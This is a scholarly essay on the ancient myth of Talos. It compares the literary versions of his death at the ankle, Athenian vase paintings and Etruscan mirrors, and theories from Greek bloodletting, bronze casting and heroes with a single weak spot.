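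Ovid's version could explain why Talos let Medea pull out the nail. If she renewed people by emptying their veins and refilling them, she could have told him that his old ichor had to come out first, and then left his vein empty. This is a guess about how a storyteller might have connected the promise with the nail, since no surviving account of Talos describes it and Ovid wrote around the beginning of the first century AD. But draining a body of its fluid is closer to what happens to Talos than boiling is.

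The Pelias story is probably the older of the two. Frazer's notes to Apollodorus describe a black-figure vase on which the ram rises from the cauldron while Medea, two daughters and the white-haired king look on. Greek painters had largely given up that technique by the middle of the fifth century BC. The promise to Talos is first recorded in the *Library*, at least four hundred years later. If one story was based on the other, the Talos story was probably based on the Pelias story. A storyteller who already had a bronze man with a nail in his ankle, and needed to bring Medea close enough to pull it out, could have adapted the trick from her best-known crime at Iolcus.

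The borrowing isn't certain, because both stories could draw on Medea's reputation for renewing bodies. Later writers credit Simonides with tales about Talos and about Medea's rejuvenation of Jason, but we have no evidence that he brought Medea and Talos together.

### Poeas and the arrow

The third account of Talos's death is also one short sentence. Apollodorus reports that some say Poeas shot Talos in the ankle and killed him. This version involves neither Medea nor any deception.

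Poeas's son Philoctetes had the bow of Heracles, which the Greeks needed to take Troy. In some accounts Poeas lit Heracles's funeral pyre and received the bow as his reward, but he can't have used it on Talos, since Heracles was still alive when the *Argo* sailed. The writer Jason Colavito calls Poeas the great archer of the Argonauts, though very little else about his part in the voyage survives. Apollonius leaves Poeas out of the long crew list in his first book, so he could not have used this version without adding him to the crew.

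Apollodorus doesn't mention the nail, the vein or the ichor in this sentence. His earlier description of Talos's body suggests that the arrow knocked out the nail or pierced the vein beside it, but the people who told this story may never have heard of a nail. An arrow in the ankle would also kill Talos if the ankle was the one place where he wasn't bronze, and a fatal shot to the foot is familiar from the story of Achilles.

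Apollodorus also does not say whether Poeas knew about the weak point, only that he shot Talos in the ankle. To hit a moving man's ankle on purpose, probably from the ship, Poeas would have needed great skill and a reason to aim there. But he could have hit it by luck while trying to drive Talos off.

### Sophocles in the margin

Sophocles's version of the weak point survives only at second hand. In the Greek that Knierim quotes, the scholiast who took Apollonius's *syrinx* to mean a bolt wrote *peronē*. The word means a pin, such as the pin of a brooch, and he almost certainly used it in that sense, because he goes on to describe the bolt in Sophocles's *Daedalus*, where it was Talos's fated weak point. Greek doctors also used *peronē* for the fibula, the thin outer bone of the lower leg, which ends at the ankle, so the gloss could conceivably have started as anatomy.

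This is the scholiast's prose summary of the play, so we can't tell whether Sophocles called the bolt a *peronē*, a *hēlos* or something else. We also can't tell from the summary whether anyone in the play pulled it out.

The rest of the play is little help. Its remains take up three pages in the standard edition of the tragic fragments, according to the reference APGRD gives. Talos apparently burned his victims to death in it, as he does in one of the stories that later writers attribute to Simonides. The plot is unknown. Daedalus built the labyrinth for Minos, but there is no evidence that the play had a scene in which he explains how a bronze man works. We also don't know whether Medea or the Argonauts appeared, or whether Sophocles told the whole story of Talos's death or had a character mention the bolt in passing. If the play was a satyr drama, the bolt may even have been part of a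 joke.

In his notes to Apollodorus, Frazer describes how Talos grazes his ankle on a jagged rock and says that Sophocles seems to have narrated "this incident", citing a scholion on the same passage of Apollonius. Knierim reports that the scholia mention a bolt with a fate attached to it, but he mentions no rock. Frazer was probably using "this incident" loosely to mean the whole death. It is safer to conclude that Sophocles included the bolt and that the graze comes from Apollonius.

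The word "fated" matters to whether the weak point was designed, because a Greek hero can be destined to die in a particular way without anyone having planned it. In Sophocles's version, Talos may therefore have been destined to die through the bolt, whatever it was for. A smith could still have carried out what was fated, but the story works without a maker.

Frazer cites two other texts in his notes to Apollodorus, but he takes no detail about the death from either. One is the Orphic *Argonautica*, a late poem in which Orpheus narrates the voyage. By Frazer's line numbers, it gives Talos three lines, too few for a detailed account of his death. It then moves on to the island of Anaphe, which is the same order of stops as in Apollonius and the reverse of the order in the *Library*. The other text is by Agatharchides, a geographer of the second century BC. Frazer cites four lines of it from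 excerpts that Photius, a Byzantine patriarch, made about a thousand years later.

### Which version is the oldest?

All three versions of Talos's death in the *Library* were in circulation by the first or second century AD, but each might have been ten years old by then, or six hundred. The order in which Apollodorus lists them doesn't help date them, because he doesn't claim to go from oldest to newest.

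Colavito has nevertheless suggested that the version in which Poeas kills Talos came first. He made the argument in a 2013 book on Jason and the Argonauts and quoted it in a 2018 blog post. In his view, Talos was originally a Cretan sun god, and the ichor in his vein is a remnant of his divinity. He argues that Classical and Hellenistic writers disliked old stories in which a Greek committed an impious act against a god or demigod, so they transferred such acts to Medea. Colavito himself says only that if this pattern holds, Poeas's arrow is the older version and Medea later took over the killing.

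Another passage in the *Library* gives some support for the pattern. Apollodorus gives two versions of how Medea's children died at Corinth. In the first, which Frazer's notes trace to Euripides, she kills them. In the second, she leaves them at an altar of Hera and the Corinthians kill them. Frazer adds that the Corinthians performed yearly rites to atone for the murder until a comparatively late date, which would be strange if their city had always blamed Medea. In an earlier story, the killers may well have been these Greeks, who were glad to have the blame shifted to Medea.

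The pattern is harder to apply to Talos. No early source mentions Poeas's arrow, but Frazer's notes to Apollodorus describe a vase, painted centuries before the *Library*, that already shows Medea beside the dying Talos. If the Poeas version came first, it must be older still, yet it doesn't appear in surviving sources until a compiler of the Roman period mentions it. That is possible, since the *Library* preserves other old material, but nothing in the text suggests it.

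The religious argument also works only if Talos was a god. To show that ichor is divine, Colavito cites the passage of the *Iliad* in which Aphrodite bleeds it, but a Greek hero has just stabbed her there. Colavito could reply that Homer was composing before writers found it offensive for a mortal to wound a god. Writers must then have begun to object early enough for Medea to have replaced Poeas by the late fifth century BC, when the vases show her at the scene.

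The opposite development is at least as easy to imagine. A later storyteller who disliked crediting a foreign sorceress could have given the killing to a Greek hero, and Poeas, the father of Philoctetes, would have been an obvious choice for a difficult shot.

It is safer to date the separate details than the complete versions.

| Detail | Earliest evidence | Date of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
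| Bolt or nail at the ankle | Sophocles, as the scholia report him, and two vases | 5th century BC |
| Medea at the scene of the death | Vase painting | Late 5th century BC |
| Hostile gaze, membrane and grazed ankle | Apollonius | 3rd century BC |
| Madness caused by drugs | Apollodorus | 1st or 2nd century AD |
| Promise of immortality | Apollodorus | 1st or 2nd century AD |
| Poeas's arrow | Apollodorus | 1st or 2nd century AD |

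The nail is early, but the promise that appears with it in the *Library* may not be, since someone could have added it at any time in the intervening centuries. The drug version isn't necessarily late just because it has no nail.

The compiler may also have split a single story into his first two versions of the death. The drug version has no physical cause of death, and the promise version doesn't explain how Medea got Talos to hold still. A story in which Medea gave him a drug that she promised would make him immortal, then drew out the nail while he was out of his mind, would fill both gaps, and "deceived" would describe all of it. The trick on Pelias combines a promise with drugs in much the same way.

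Apollodorus evidently thought he was reporting rival accounts, and he may have been right. But if he, or a handbook he used, split one story into two, neither half would be older than the other.

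## The vase paintings: a tool at the ankle

The written sources mention a nail in Talos's ankle but don't describe how anyone removed it. Three Athenian vases, painted 150 to 200 years before Apollonius wrote, show the killing. On two of them, two men hold Talos while someone crouches at his leg with a tool. All three vases are kraters, large bowls in which Greeks mixed wine with water, and were exported to Italy. Their painters used the red-figure technique, which leaves the figures the orange-red of the clay against a black background.

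### The Ruvo krater

The best known of the three comes from a cemetery at Ruvo, in southern Italy, and is now in the town's Jatta museum. Scholars call its unknown artist the Talos Painter after this scene. Talos, in the middle, falls backwards into the arms of Castor and Pollux, twin brothers in the *Argo*'s crew, whom the Greeks called the Dioskouroi ("sons of Zeus"). Medea stands to the left in a patterned suit and a Persian cap, looking at Talos. Behind her is the *Argo*, with a ladder down from its stern and the brothers Zetes and Calais on board. The sea god Poseidon and his wife Amphitrite sit watching on the right, and below them a woman runs away.

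The painter wrote names beside most of these figures, so the subject is certain. Oxford's Classical Art Research Centre (CARC) transcribes them in its record 217518. Talos's name has lost its first two letters. The fleeing woman's name is doubtful. Cook (1914) calls her Krete, the nymph of the island, in *The Sun as a Bronze Man*, the part of *Zeus* on Talos, and CARC lists "Krete" among the names. But according to a footnote in the same record, only one scholar, Heydemann, saw those letters, and four others could not find them. She may still be Krete, though some scholars prefer Europa.

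Nobody on this vase is working at Talos's ankle, and neither Cook nor CARC mentions a nail there. Medea has a container. Cook saw it as a basket of herbs, and Ancient World Magazine describes it as an embroidered sack. Adrienne Mayor (2019), in *Dioses y robots*, the Spanish edition of *Gods and Robots*, calls it a bowl of drugs.

Cook adds that Medea fixes Talos with the evil eye and mutters a spell, and Buxton says that she launches deathly glances at him. Both had read Apollonius, who wrote after the vase was painted. Medea is looking at Talos, but so are Poseidon and Amphitrite, who mean him no harm as far as we know. The vase is compatible with a killing gaze but is poor evidence that anyone told of one in the fifth century.

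Much of what viewers see in the scene is their own interpretation, even with a minor figure like the young man on the ladder. Cook says he is scrambling back to the ship in alarm, but the entry on Talos in LIMC, the standard dictionary of mythological images, describes him as coming ashore.

Talos's body is white, with details in brown and yellow. Mayor thinks this coloring represents bronze, because vase painters used the same yellowish white for Greek soldiers' bronze breastplates shaped like a muscular chest. Mayor is very probably right, since Talos's torso looks like one of those breastplates and everyone agrees that he was made of bronze. White alone need not mean metal, because Athenian painters had long used it for women's skin.

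Mayor also reports that a classicist saw a tear falling from Talos's right eye. In the book, she adds that the line could be a seam in the metal, like the other reddish lines that mark out his anatomy. She omits this caution in Rorotoko's *Gods and Robots* (2019), an online article introducing the book, where she states that the painter dabbed "a teardrop on his bronze cheek". The book's version is more reliable, because neither Cook's detailed description nor CARC's record mentions a tear. The painter may well have wanted us to pity Talos, who collapses like any dying man, but the tear is too uncertain to prove it.

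### The Montesarchio krater

The figures on the krater from Montesarchio, near Benevento, are unlabelled, and scholars at first disagreed about what it showed. Martin Robertson traces the argument in *The Death of Talos* (1977). In 1972 D. Gourevitch included the vase in an article on the treatment of Philoctetes, whom the Greeks left on Lemnos after a snake bit his foot on the way to Troy. A year later Albin Lesky identified the scene as the death of Talos, but the excavator, G. d'Henry, then returned to the Philoctetes interpretation.

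Anyone who did not know the other two vases could take this scene for surgery. A bearded man, slightly larger than the others, sinks back into the arms of two young men. A youth kneels at his foot and applies an implement to a small round object at the ankle. A woman with a bowl bends over the youth, and a second woman stands behind her. The beard also supports the case for Philoctetes, since the Talos of the Ruvo krater is beardless. So does Mayor's description, which emphasizes the white paint on the krater but mentions none here.

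Two things suggest that the scene shows Talos. The small, bearded, winged figure beside the ankle is probably Thanatos, the god of death, who would be out of place at the treatment of Philoctetes, who recovered and fought at Troy. The scene also closely resembles the one on the vase from Spina, where part of Medea's name survives, and this is hard to explain if it doesn't show Talos. Robertson accepted Lesky's identification, as does LIMC.

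Mayor calls the kneeling youth Jason, both in the book and in a later article, *Talos, Pandora, and the Trojan Horse as Products of Technology*. This is a reasonable guess, because Medea leans over the youth as if they were working together, and Jason is the Argonaut she helps everywhere else. But no inscription names the youth, and no ancient text has Jason touch Talos. CARC identifies Jason on the other side of the Ruvo krater, wearing a broad-brimmed hat and standing with the goddess Hera, and he plays no part in the killing there. The youth at Montesarchio could be any of the younger Argonauts.

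The round object is very likely the nail. It is in the right place, and the youth is using a tool on it, which would be an odd way to treat a vein or a membrane. The painting shows only a dot, though, so the identification depends on two texts. One is the *Library*, written some five centuries after the vase, but the other is the report of the pin in Sophocles, who was alive when the vase was painted.

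### The fragments from Spina

Only part of the third vase survives. Excavators found it loose near a tomb at Spina, an Etruscan port on the Adriatic. Talos is white again and falls back between two men, almost certainly Castor and Pollux, who wear patterned tunics, boots and cloaks. Talos's head and feet are missing. Medea crouches at the left with a blade in one hand and a box on her knee, and a small winged figure stretches his arms towards Talos's lower leg. The head and torso of a second woman, further to the right, are lost.

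CARC's record 217532 places the last four letters of Medea's name at the far left, level with Pollux's knees. It also cites John Beazley, who sorted thousands of Athenian vases by painter. He saw that this Talos repeats the one on the Ruvo krater, and that Pollux has a similar pose and cloak, but he thought a different artist had painted the fragments. The fragments connect the other two vases because they show a white Talos, as on the Ruvo krater, and someone with a tool at his leg, as on the Montesarchio vase.

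Knierim counts two vases that show a bolt at the ankle. If the Spina vase is one of them, his count needs a qualification, because Talos's ankle no longer survives on that vase. Medea's blade does survive, but we have to infer from the Montesarchio krater what she meant to do with it.

| Vase | Likely date | What Medea has | Who is at the ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montesarchio | c. 440–430 BC | A bowl | A kneeling youth with an implement, and a small winged figure |
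| Ruvo | c. 410–390 BC | A bowl, basket or bag | Nobody |
| Spina | c. 400 BC | A blade and a box | Medea, and a small winged figure |

These dates are estimated from style, and published estimates vary, sometimes within one author's work. Mayor dates the Ruvo krater to 410–400 BC in her book and to about 425 in her article. University of Victoria's *Talos Painter*, a slide record, gives 410, and CARC's short entry on Talos gives 400–390. Stanford News (2019) captions a vase with the death of Talos "about 450 B.C.", which is too early for any vase but the one from Montesarchio. Mayor's text dates the Montesarchio vase to 440–430 in the book and to about 450 in the article. CARC's records for the Ruvo and Spina vases both give a range of 425 to 375, but each also includes the narrower date "late fifth" century. The order is fairly secure, with Montesarchio first and the other two a generation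 later.

### Death or Eros?

CARC lists the small winged figure on the Spina fragments as Eros, the god of love, and some scholars have taken the damaged woman nearby for Aphrodite, his mother. If the figure at Talos's ankle is Eros, it would be the only hint in any picture that desire played a part in Talos's death.

Death is the better identification. The winged figure on the Montesarchio krater has a beard, which rules out Eros, and he is in the same place as the disputed figure, doing much the same thing. Mayor says he is holding Talos's foot steady, though LIMC describes him only as hovering and gesturing towards the round object. It would be strange if a later painter had kept the composition and gesture but replaced Death with Eros. Robertson, who also preferred Death, cites a group of vases on which Hypnos, the god of sleep and Death's brother, attends the giant Alcyoneus while Heracles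 attacks him. A winged spirit hovering over a doomed giant was therefore already familiar to Athenian painters. CARC suggests, with a question mark, that the damaged woman is Athena, but too little of her is left to decide.

The strongest support for Aphrodite comes from outside Athens, on an Etruscan mirror.

### The Etruscan mirrors

The Etruscans of central Italy imported Greek vases and engraved Greek myths on the backs of their bronze mirrors. Mayor describes a mirror in the British Museum, which she dates to about 460 BC. If it shows Talos, it is an earlier image of him than any of the vases. Two men, identified by labels as Castor and Pollux, struggle with a third, called Chaluchasu. A woman opens a small box with one hand and reaches for his leg with the other, much as Medea does at Spina, but she is labeled Turan, the Etruscan name for Aphrodite.

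Whether this is the death of Talos depends partly on the name Chaluchasu. Panofka suggested in 1846 that it comes from the Greek word for bronze and means "the bronze man", and Ludwig Curtius revived the idea a century later. Beazley did not propose Talos. He thought the name might be a form of Calchas, the name of a Greek seer, but said it could not be the Calchas we know. Robertson, who sets out this debate in a footnote, thought Talos likely.

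The box and the outstretched hand are better evidence than the name. But a man between two attackers was a common design, and the man was not always Talos. Robertson agrees with earlier scholars that one such mirror, on which the victim kneels with his hands apparently tied, shows Amycus, a king whom Pollux beat in a boxing match on the outward voyage. On two others, in Berlin, the attackers have beards and wings, so Curtius supposed a version in which Zetes and Calais, the winged sons of the north wind, took the twins' place and caught Talos.

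The men on the mirrors are locked in a struggle, and it is unclear who is winning. Robertson writes of Castor and Pollux seizing Chaluchasu. Mayor, in her caption for the same kind of scene, describes Talos crushing the twins against his chest, as he did the Sardinians in the story attributed to Simonides. She concludes that the Etruscans admired him as a guardian who drove off invaders. At most, the mirrors suggest that the twins were already fighting Talos in some version of the story by the middle of the fifth century. Neither scholar describes a nail or a tool on any of the mirrors.

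### A killing by several people

In every surviving text, one person brings about Talos's death, either Medea or Poeas. On the vases, several people share the work. Two men hold Talos while Medea stands by with her container. On the Montesarchio vase a fourth person does the cutting or pulling, and on the Spina vase Medea does it herself. In 1914, when he could have known only the Ruvo krater, Cook concluded that it showed a version of the story that is otherwise lost. The other two vases support his conclusion.

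The setting also differs from that in Apollonius, where Medea attacks from the ship. On the Ruvo krater, the ladder is down and the Argonauts are on the beach. On this point the vases agree with the nail version in the *Library*, in which someone also has to be ashore.

The vase paintings may also help decide whether the drugs and the nail, which Apollodorus lists separately, once belonged to the same death. On the Montesarchio vase, Medea's bowl and what seems to be the nail are in the same picture. If the bowl holds a drug, some people in fifth-century Athens told a single story in which Medea drugged Talos and an Argonaut then opened his ankle. But we can't see into the bowl, and it might be there to catch the ichor or just to identify the woman as Medea.

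The twins' part is harder to judge. They could be overpowering Talos or catching him as he faints, and a painter could combine both moments in one image. They may also owe their prominence to the place where the design began. Mayor suggests that the vases copy large wall paintings by Polygnotus and Micon, two famous artists of fifth-century Athens. Pausanias reports that Micon painted the Argonauts in the temple of Castor and Pollux there. If he included Talos, which nobody records, he had good reason to give the temple's gods the leading role. A shared model in the temple would explain why two vase painters made such similar figures of Talos and Pollux. It would also mean that the twins' share in the killing was a compliment to them rather than an old part of the story.

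None of the vases can show whether Medea promised Talos anything, because the painters wrote no speech. Mayor's article nevertheless says that Medea persuaded Talos to let Jason take out the bolt. This combines the promise in the *Library* with the kneeling youth at Montesarchio, and no ancient source has both. The pictures may count slightly against the promise, since the twins should not need to restrain someone who has agreed to the operation. But if Talos is already dying, they could be holding him up, and he could have agreed a moment earlier.

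The vases also don't show who made the weak point, or whether anybody did. Hephaestus is not listed among the figures on any of them. Mayor sees an indirect reference to him in the ornamental border of the Ruvo krater, where a repeated shape looks to her like a pair of pincers closing on the head of a nail. She points out that the same border runs round a krater of about 420 BC on which a satyr brings a tool to free Hera from a chair that Hephaestus had built to trap her. The idea is ingenious, but it rests on only two vases, and she acknowledges that scholars have hardly studied whether such borders mean anything. To test it, someone would have to look for the same pattern on vases unrelated to Hephaestus.

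Her other argument is that a being destroyed with a tool must be a product of technology, and modern captions accordingly call Talos a robot. But two early scholars of the Montesarchio krater thought the youth using a tool on an ankle was treating a wounded man, which is a good reason to doubt her argument.

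## Ancient medicine, metalwork and story patterns as explanations of the vein

Some scholars understandably mistook the Montesarchio scene for a medical treatment, since Greek doctors did cut patients at the ankle. Some modern writers think this practice explains Talos's anatomy. Others point to the way Greeks cast hollow bronze statues, or to heroes such as Achilles, whom an enemy could kill by wounding one small part of the body. A full explanation would have to show why Talos has only one vein and why a wound at the ankle empties it.

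### Bleeding a patient at the ankle

The closest medical parallel is in chapter 11 of *The Nature of Man*, a treatise attributed to the Greek doctor Hippocrates. Scholars usually date it to around 400 BC. The treatise describes four pairs of large blood vessels, all of which begin in the head, and two of these pairs reach the ankles.

One pair of vessels runs from the back of the head, down the outside of the neck, along the spine and through the calves to the outer side of the ankles and the feet. For pain in the back and loins, the author therefore tells doctors to open a vessel behind the knee or at the outer ankle. Another pair runs from near the ears through the neck, deep beside the spine, into the testicles and thighs, and on to the inner side of the ankles. For pain in the loins and testicles, the advice is to cut behind the knee or at the inner ankle.

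The idea is that the vessel at the ankle also passes through the painful place, so bleeding the ankle will relieve the pain. One English translation obscures this by ending the chapter with a rule that doctors should cut as close as possible to the source of the pain. Knierim takes the rule to mean that they should cut far from the source, which fits the rest of the chapter much better, since the ankle is far from the loins.

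Aristotle, in *The History of Animals*, quotes almost the same account and attributes it to a doctor called Polybus. Knierim cites both texts, but they agree so closely that they count as one source. Aristotle then says that everyone who thinks the veins start in the head is mistaken, but he does not dispute that surgeons bled people at the ankle.

Talos's vein follows a similar route, running from the neck to the ankles in Apollodorus. Anyone who had watched a doctor at work would have known that a large vessel comes near the surface at the ankle. Apollonius's version is especially close to medicine because he replaces the nail with a membrane and uses words that doctors also used.

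The match is less good in other respects. Talos has only one vein, whereas a patient has eight of these large vessels. The doctors' vessels run from the head to the feet, but Talos's vein starts at the neck and, if editors have corrected the text of the *Library* rightly, ends at the nail. A doctor pierces the side of a vessel, while Medea unstops the end of one. In Mayor's retelling, ichor is pumped from Talos's head to his feet, which is closer to the medical scheme than the Greek is, but no ancient account of Talos mentions pumping, or his head in this connection.

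Talos's death is also too simple to fit the theory in *The Nature of Man*, which says that people need blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile, and would die if any of the four were missing. But chapter 6 describes opponents who had seen blood flow out of the fatally wounded and concluded that blood was the soul. Talos's death resembles their theory, because he has one fluid and dies when it runs out. A storyteller could have had this idea without any medical theory, after seeing a man or an animal bleed to death.

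Buxton and Mayor draw different conclusions from the medical texts. According to Knierim, Buxton starts from the vessel connecting the inner ankle with the genitals, and suggests that the wound has implications for Talos's sexuality and points to an impaired ability to have children. Knierim uses the same connection in his own argument about lovesick giants.

The sexual reading depends on which side of the ankle was wounded, because the vessel on the inner side runs to the testicles and the one on the outer side runs to the back. Neither Apollonius nor Apollodorus says which side it was. There are stories about the love affairs of a Cretan called Talos, but Knierim notes that their brief sources mention neither his size nor whether he was bronze. The sexual reading is possible for Apollonius, whose learned readers might have enjoyed working it out, but there is little reason to think it explains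 why storytellers first put a nail in Talos's ankle.

Mayor is more interested in the bloodletting. *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, Bruce Bower's review of her book in Science News, reports her argument that the weak point was chosen for a biological reason, because medical texts describe a thick vein at the ankle as the best one for draining blood. *The Nature of Man* supports only part of this. It calls these the largest vessels in the body, but it never ranks the ankle first, and both times it recommends the ankle, it mentions the back of the knee before it. Mayor may also have had other medical texts in mind.

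The treatise *The Nature of Man* also cannot be the source of the idea, because it is usually dated some decades after the Montesarchio krater, which probably shows the nail. Doctors may well have been bleeding people at the ankle for generations before anyone wrote down a theory of it, and that practice could have influenced the story.

If medical bloodletting did influence the story, it would help explain why Talos apparently lets Medea get at his ankle in the *Library*. A Greek audience would not have found it strange for a healer to offer to improve someone's health and then open a vein at the ankle, though a doctor would have stopped the bleeding. But no ancient writer makes the comparison, and we don't know whether the promise of immortality is old enough for fifth-century medicine to have shaped it.

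Medical knowledge doesn't show whether a maker planned the weak point. Large vessels pass close to the surface of the human ankle, and ancient doctors made use of them. A smith who copied a human body in bronze might have copied this vulnerable place too, without wanting anyone to be able to kill his creation. If somebody chose the ankle for a biological reason, as Mayor argues, that person was first of all a storyteller, and Talos could still be someone nobody designed within the story.

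### Casting a hollow statue

Cook suggested that the vein recalls lost-wax casting, the method Greeks used to make hollow bronze statues. He describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The sculptor makes a rough model of the figure in clay or plaster, which will be the core. He coats it with wax and works on the wax until every detail satisfies him.
2. He pushes bronze pins, about half an inch square, through the wax and into the core. Their outer ends stick out like pins in a pincushion.
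3. He covers the wax with a thin liquid clay made of finely powdered pottery, and then with thicker and coarser layers. These form the outer mould and hold the projecting ends of the pins.
4. He heats the whole thing in a furnace or over a fire in a pit. The wax melts and runs out through channels in the mould, which leaves an empty space the shape of the statue. The pins keep the core from moving.
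5. He pours molten bronze into the space through a hole in each foot.
6. When the metal is cold, he breaks off the mould, cuts the pins level with the surface, takes the core out through the soles of the feet and finishes the bronze by hand.

Lost-wax casting was old enough to have influenced the myth. Hunt, in *The Long History of Lost Wax Casting*, traces it to the first civilisations of the Near East. Mayor points out that smiths in Sardinia, where Simonides is said to have placed Talos before he came to Crete, made many bronze figures this way between about 950 and 700 BC. This suggests a possible link, but founders can cast small figures solid, without a core, which leaves no hollow that anyone could mistake for a vein.

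Cook proposed his idea cautiously, calling it "tempting" to explain parts of the myth this way and writing that "one may suspect" that the hollow, with its pins, was the fact behind the vein. Colavito is much more confident in *Adrienne Mayor Says Talos Was an Ancient Fantasy Robot*. He treats the vein and bolt as explained once we accept that people identified Talos with a statue, and says that Cook "famously argued" for this. Some parts of the comparison fit better than others.

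| Talos | A statue cast as Cook describes | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| One vein from neck to ankles | One hollow from head to heel | Fairly well, though the shapes differ |
| One nail | Many pins, all over the body | Badly |
| The nail keeps the ichor in | The pins keep the core in position | Badly |
| An opening at the ankle | A hole in each foot | Well |
| Talos dies when his ichor runs out | The statue is almost finished when its core comes out | Only in that something leaves through the foot |

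The hollow in a lost-wax bronze statue takes up nearly the whole figure, so it is not much like a vein. *Bronzework*, a study of Greek casting methods, explains that sculptors could bring the core so close to the final surface that the metal is rarely more than three millimetres thick. A storyteller who knew what statues were like inside would more naturally have imagined Talos as a bronze skin full of ichor than as a man with a narrow vessel running down him.

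The nail is a bigger problem, since it is the detail that makes people think of metalwork. Cook's translation of the *Library* made it seem closer to the founder's pins. In *Talos in Crete*, the opening part of his discussion, the vein has a nail "thrust through it", as the pins go through the wax, but the Greek says only that the nail was firmly in place. The founder also uses many pins, and none of them is a stopper. Pulling one out of a finished statue would leave a small hole in the bronze, and nothing would come out.

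The comparison with casting is strongest at the opening in the foot, where liquid metal enters the statue. In Apollonius, the ichor flows out at Talos's ankle like molten lead. But Apollonius's version has no nail, and Apollodorus's, which has one, does not mention lead, so the two details that most resemble casting come from different versions of the story.

Cook also wondered whether the fire under the mould explains why Talos jumps into a fire in one of the stories attributed to Simonides. This explanation is unnecessary, because in that story Talos is already a finished bronze man and heats himself so that he can burn the Sardinians.

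There is other evidence that people connected the name Talos with crafts. Cook discusses an Athenian Talos, a nephew of Daedalus, who was supposed to have invented the saw, compasses and potter's wheel. Daedalus was jealous of him and pushed him off the Acropolis. Cook thought the Athenian and the Cretan were originally the same figure, a sun god. Even if they were not, Athenians who knew both stories might have transferred details from one to the other. But the Athenian Talos is a craftsman rather than something a craftsman made, and nobody says he had an unusual vein.

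Colavito adds a bronze statue to the argument. He writes that Simonides and Demon, an antiquarian of about 300 BC, reported that Talos was the same as Kronos, the god to whom the Carthaginians sacrificed children. As Cook summarises the passages, neither writer says this. Simonides told of Talos and the Sardinians, Demon described Sardinian sacrifices to Kronos, and a third writer, Kleitarchos, described a bronze Kronos with its hands held out over a furnace. All three were trying to explain the phrase "sardonic smile". Cook inferred that some people had identified Talos with Kronos, which is a reasonable guess, but in his summary none of these writers calls Talos a statue.

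If Cook was right about the vein, the weak point is an unintended by-product of manufacture. A founder leaves holes in the feet to pour the bronze in and get the core out.

Colavito uses Cook's idea that the story borrowed details from the foundry against Mayor, and complains that she describes it and then drops it. But the idea would partly help her, because people would have borrowed those details only if they already imagined Talos as an object that someone had cast. Apollonius, who places Talos in a bronze race, doesn't go that far. Cook's idea therefore supports the view that Talos had a maker, but it doesn't explain why the maker would have wanted a weak point.

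### The hero with one weak spot

Talos can be killed in only one place, which neither ancient medicine nor metalwork explains. The obvious comparison is with other stories. A hero or monster whom weapons cannot hurt is frightening, but the storyteller usually has to kill him in the end. A single weak spot allows this without making him less formidable beforehand. Achilles, the best-known example, also has his weak spot at the foot.

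Homer's Achilles can be wounded. In Book 21 of the *Iliad*, a spear grazes his arm and draws blood. The earliest evidence for a wound at his ankle is a vase of about 540 BC, now lost but recorded in a drawing, on which Achilles lies dead with an arrow through his ankle. We can't tell from the picture whether he would have survived an arrow anywhere else.

That idea first appears clearly in Statius, who wrote at the end of the first century AD. In his version, the sea goddess Thetis dips her baby son Achilles in the river Styx to protect him. Later retellings explain that the water did not touch the heel by which she held him.

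The earliest evidence for Talos's weak point dates from the fifth century BC. Apollonius already treats it as the only part of his body where a wound can kill him. In the second century BC, Agatharchides refers to a story that Talos, unlike any other living thing, had his life in his ankle.

So borrowing could have gone in both directions. The picture of a dead Achilles with an arrow in his ankle is about a century older than any evidence for Talos's nail, so the location of Talos's wound could have come from Achilles. But the belief that the hero could be killed only through the ankle is attested for Talos centuries before it is for Achilles. That belief could just as well have passed from Talos to Achilles, who already had a famous wound there.

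The scholars who think that the story of Achilles's heel is older than Statius may be right, because so much Greek literature is lost. Agatharchides's use of the word "alone" about Talos is weak evidence against them, since it would be odd if everyone in the second century BC knew that Achilles had the same weakness. But Agatharchides may have been exaggerating, or he may have thought that having one's life in the ankle was stranger than having an ankle that weapons could pierce.

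The version in which Poeas kills Talos is the most like the death of Achilles. In the surviving summary of the end of Apollodorus's *Library*, Paris and Apollo shoot Achilles in the ankle, and Apollodorus uses almost the same words for Poeas's shot at Talos. Someone may well have modelled this version on Achilles. Modern writers add to the resemblance, as when OGCMA, an online guide to classical myth in the arts, says Poeas shot Talos in his "vulnerable heel", though the Greek word means "ankle".

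The resemblance between Talos's name and the talus, a bone in the ankle, is a coincidence as far as the story's origin is concerned. *Talus* is a Latin word, and the story was already being told in Greek in the fifth century BC.

Talos may not owe his weak point to Achilles, since Greeks told a similar story about Ajax, another hero of the Trojan War. In a lost play by Aeschylus, Ajax tries to kill himself, but his sword bends against his skin until a goddess shows him where it will go in. Aeschylus died in about 456 BC, before any of the three Talos vases was painted, so Athenians already knew this kind of story by then, though Ajax's weak spot was in a different part of the body from Talos's.

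A storyteller could defeat an invulnerable character without giving him a weak point. In the first book of the Argonautica, Apollonius mentions Caeneus, a warrior whom the centaurs could not wound, so they hammered him into the ground with tree trunks. The Argonauts might have trapped or drowned Talos. The plot requires Talos to be beatable, but that doesn't explain why he has a vein.

They do not settle on the ankle either, though there are practical reasons why it suited Talos as a weak point. He spends his life running round Crete, so an ankle injury stops him from doing his work. A standing man also loses more fluid through a hole near the ground than through one higher up. And Greeks knew that foot injuries could be serious. *Fractures*, a surgical treatise that modern editors print with *The Nature of Man*, warns that a badly crushed heel can lead to fever, trembling and mental disturbance,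 and can kill within days.

In the stories about Achilles and Ajax, the weak spot is usually an accident. Thetis meant to protect all of Achilles. In one ancient account, Heracles wrapped the infant Ajax in his lion skin, and Ajax stayed vulnerable only where the skin did not cover him. In both stories the protector missed a place, which is close to what we would call an exploitable flaw. No surviving source says this about Talos, and no ancient writer seems to have claimed that Hephaestus ran out of bronze at the ankle. We can be fairly sure only that the storyteller meant Talos to have a weak spot.

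These comparisons do not explain the nail. Achilles has nothing in his heel that an enemy could pull out, doctors did not plug veins with bronze, and the founder's pins do not hold anything in. A jar is a better comparison, since it needs an opening for filling and a stopper to keep the contents in. If Hephaestus made Talos and filled him with ichor, he would have needed both. The nail would then be deliberate, but its purpose would be to keep Talos alive. This too is a guess, since no ancient source describes how the ichor got into him.

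## Modern readings of the vein as a kill switch or a flaw

The idea that somebody built Talos, filled him with ichor and sealed him now comes mainly from Adrienne Mayor. In *Gods and Robots* (2018) she argues that the Greeks imagined him as a machine, and journalists have widely repeated her description, often without her caveats. Largely because of her, people now discuss Talos's ankle in terms from engineering and computer security.

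### Was Talos a machine?

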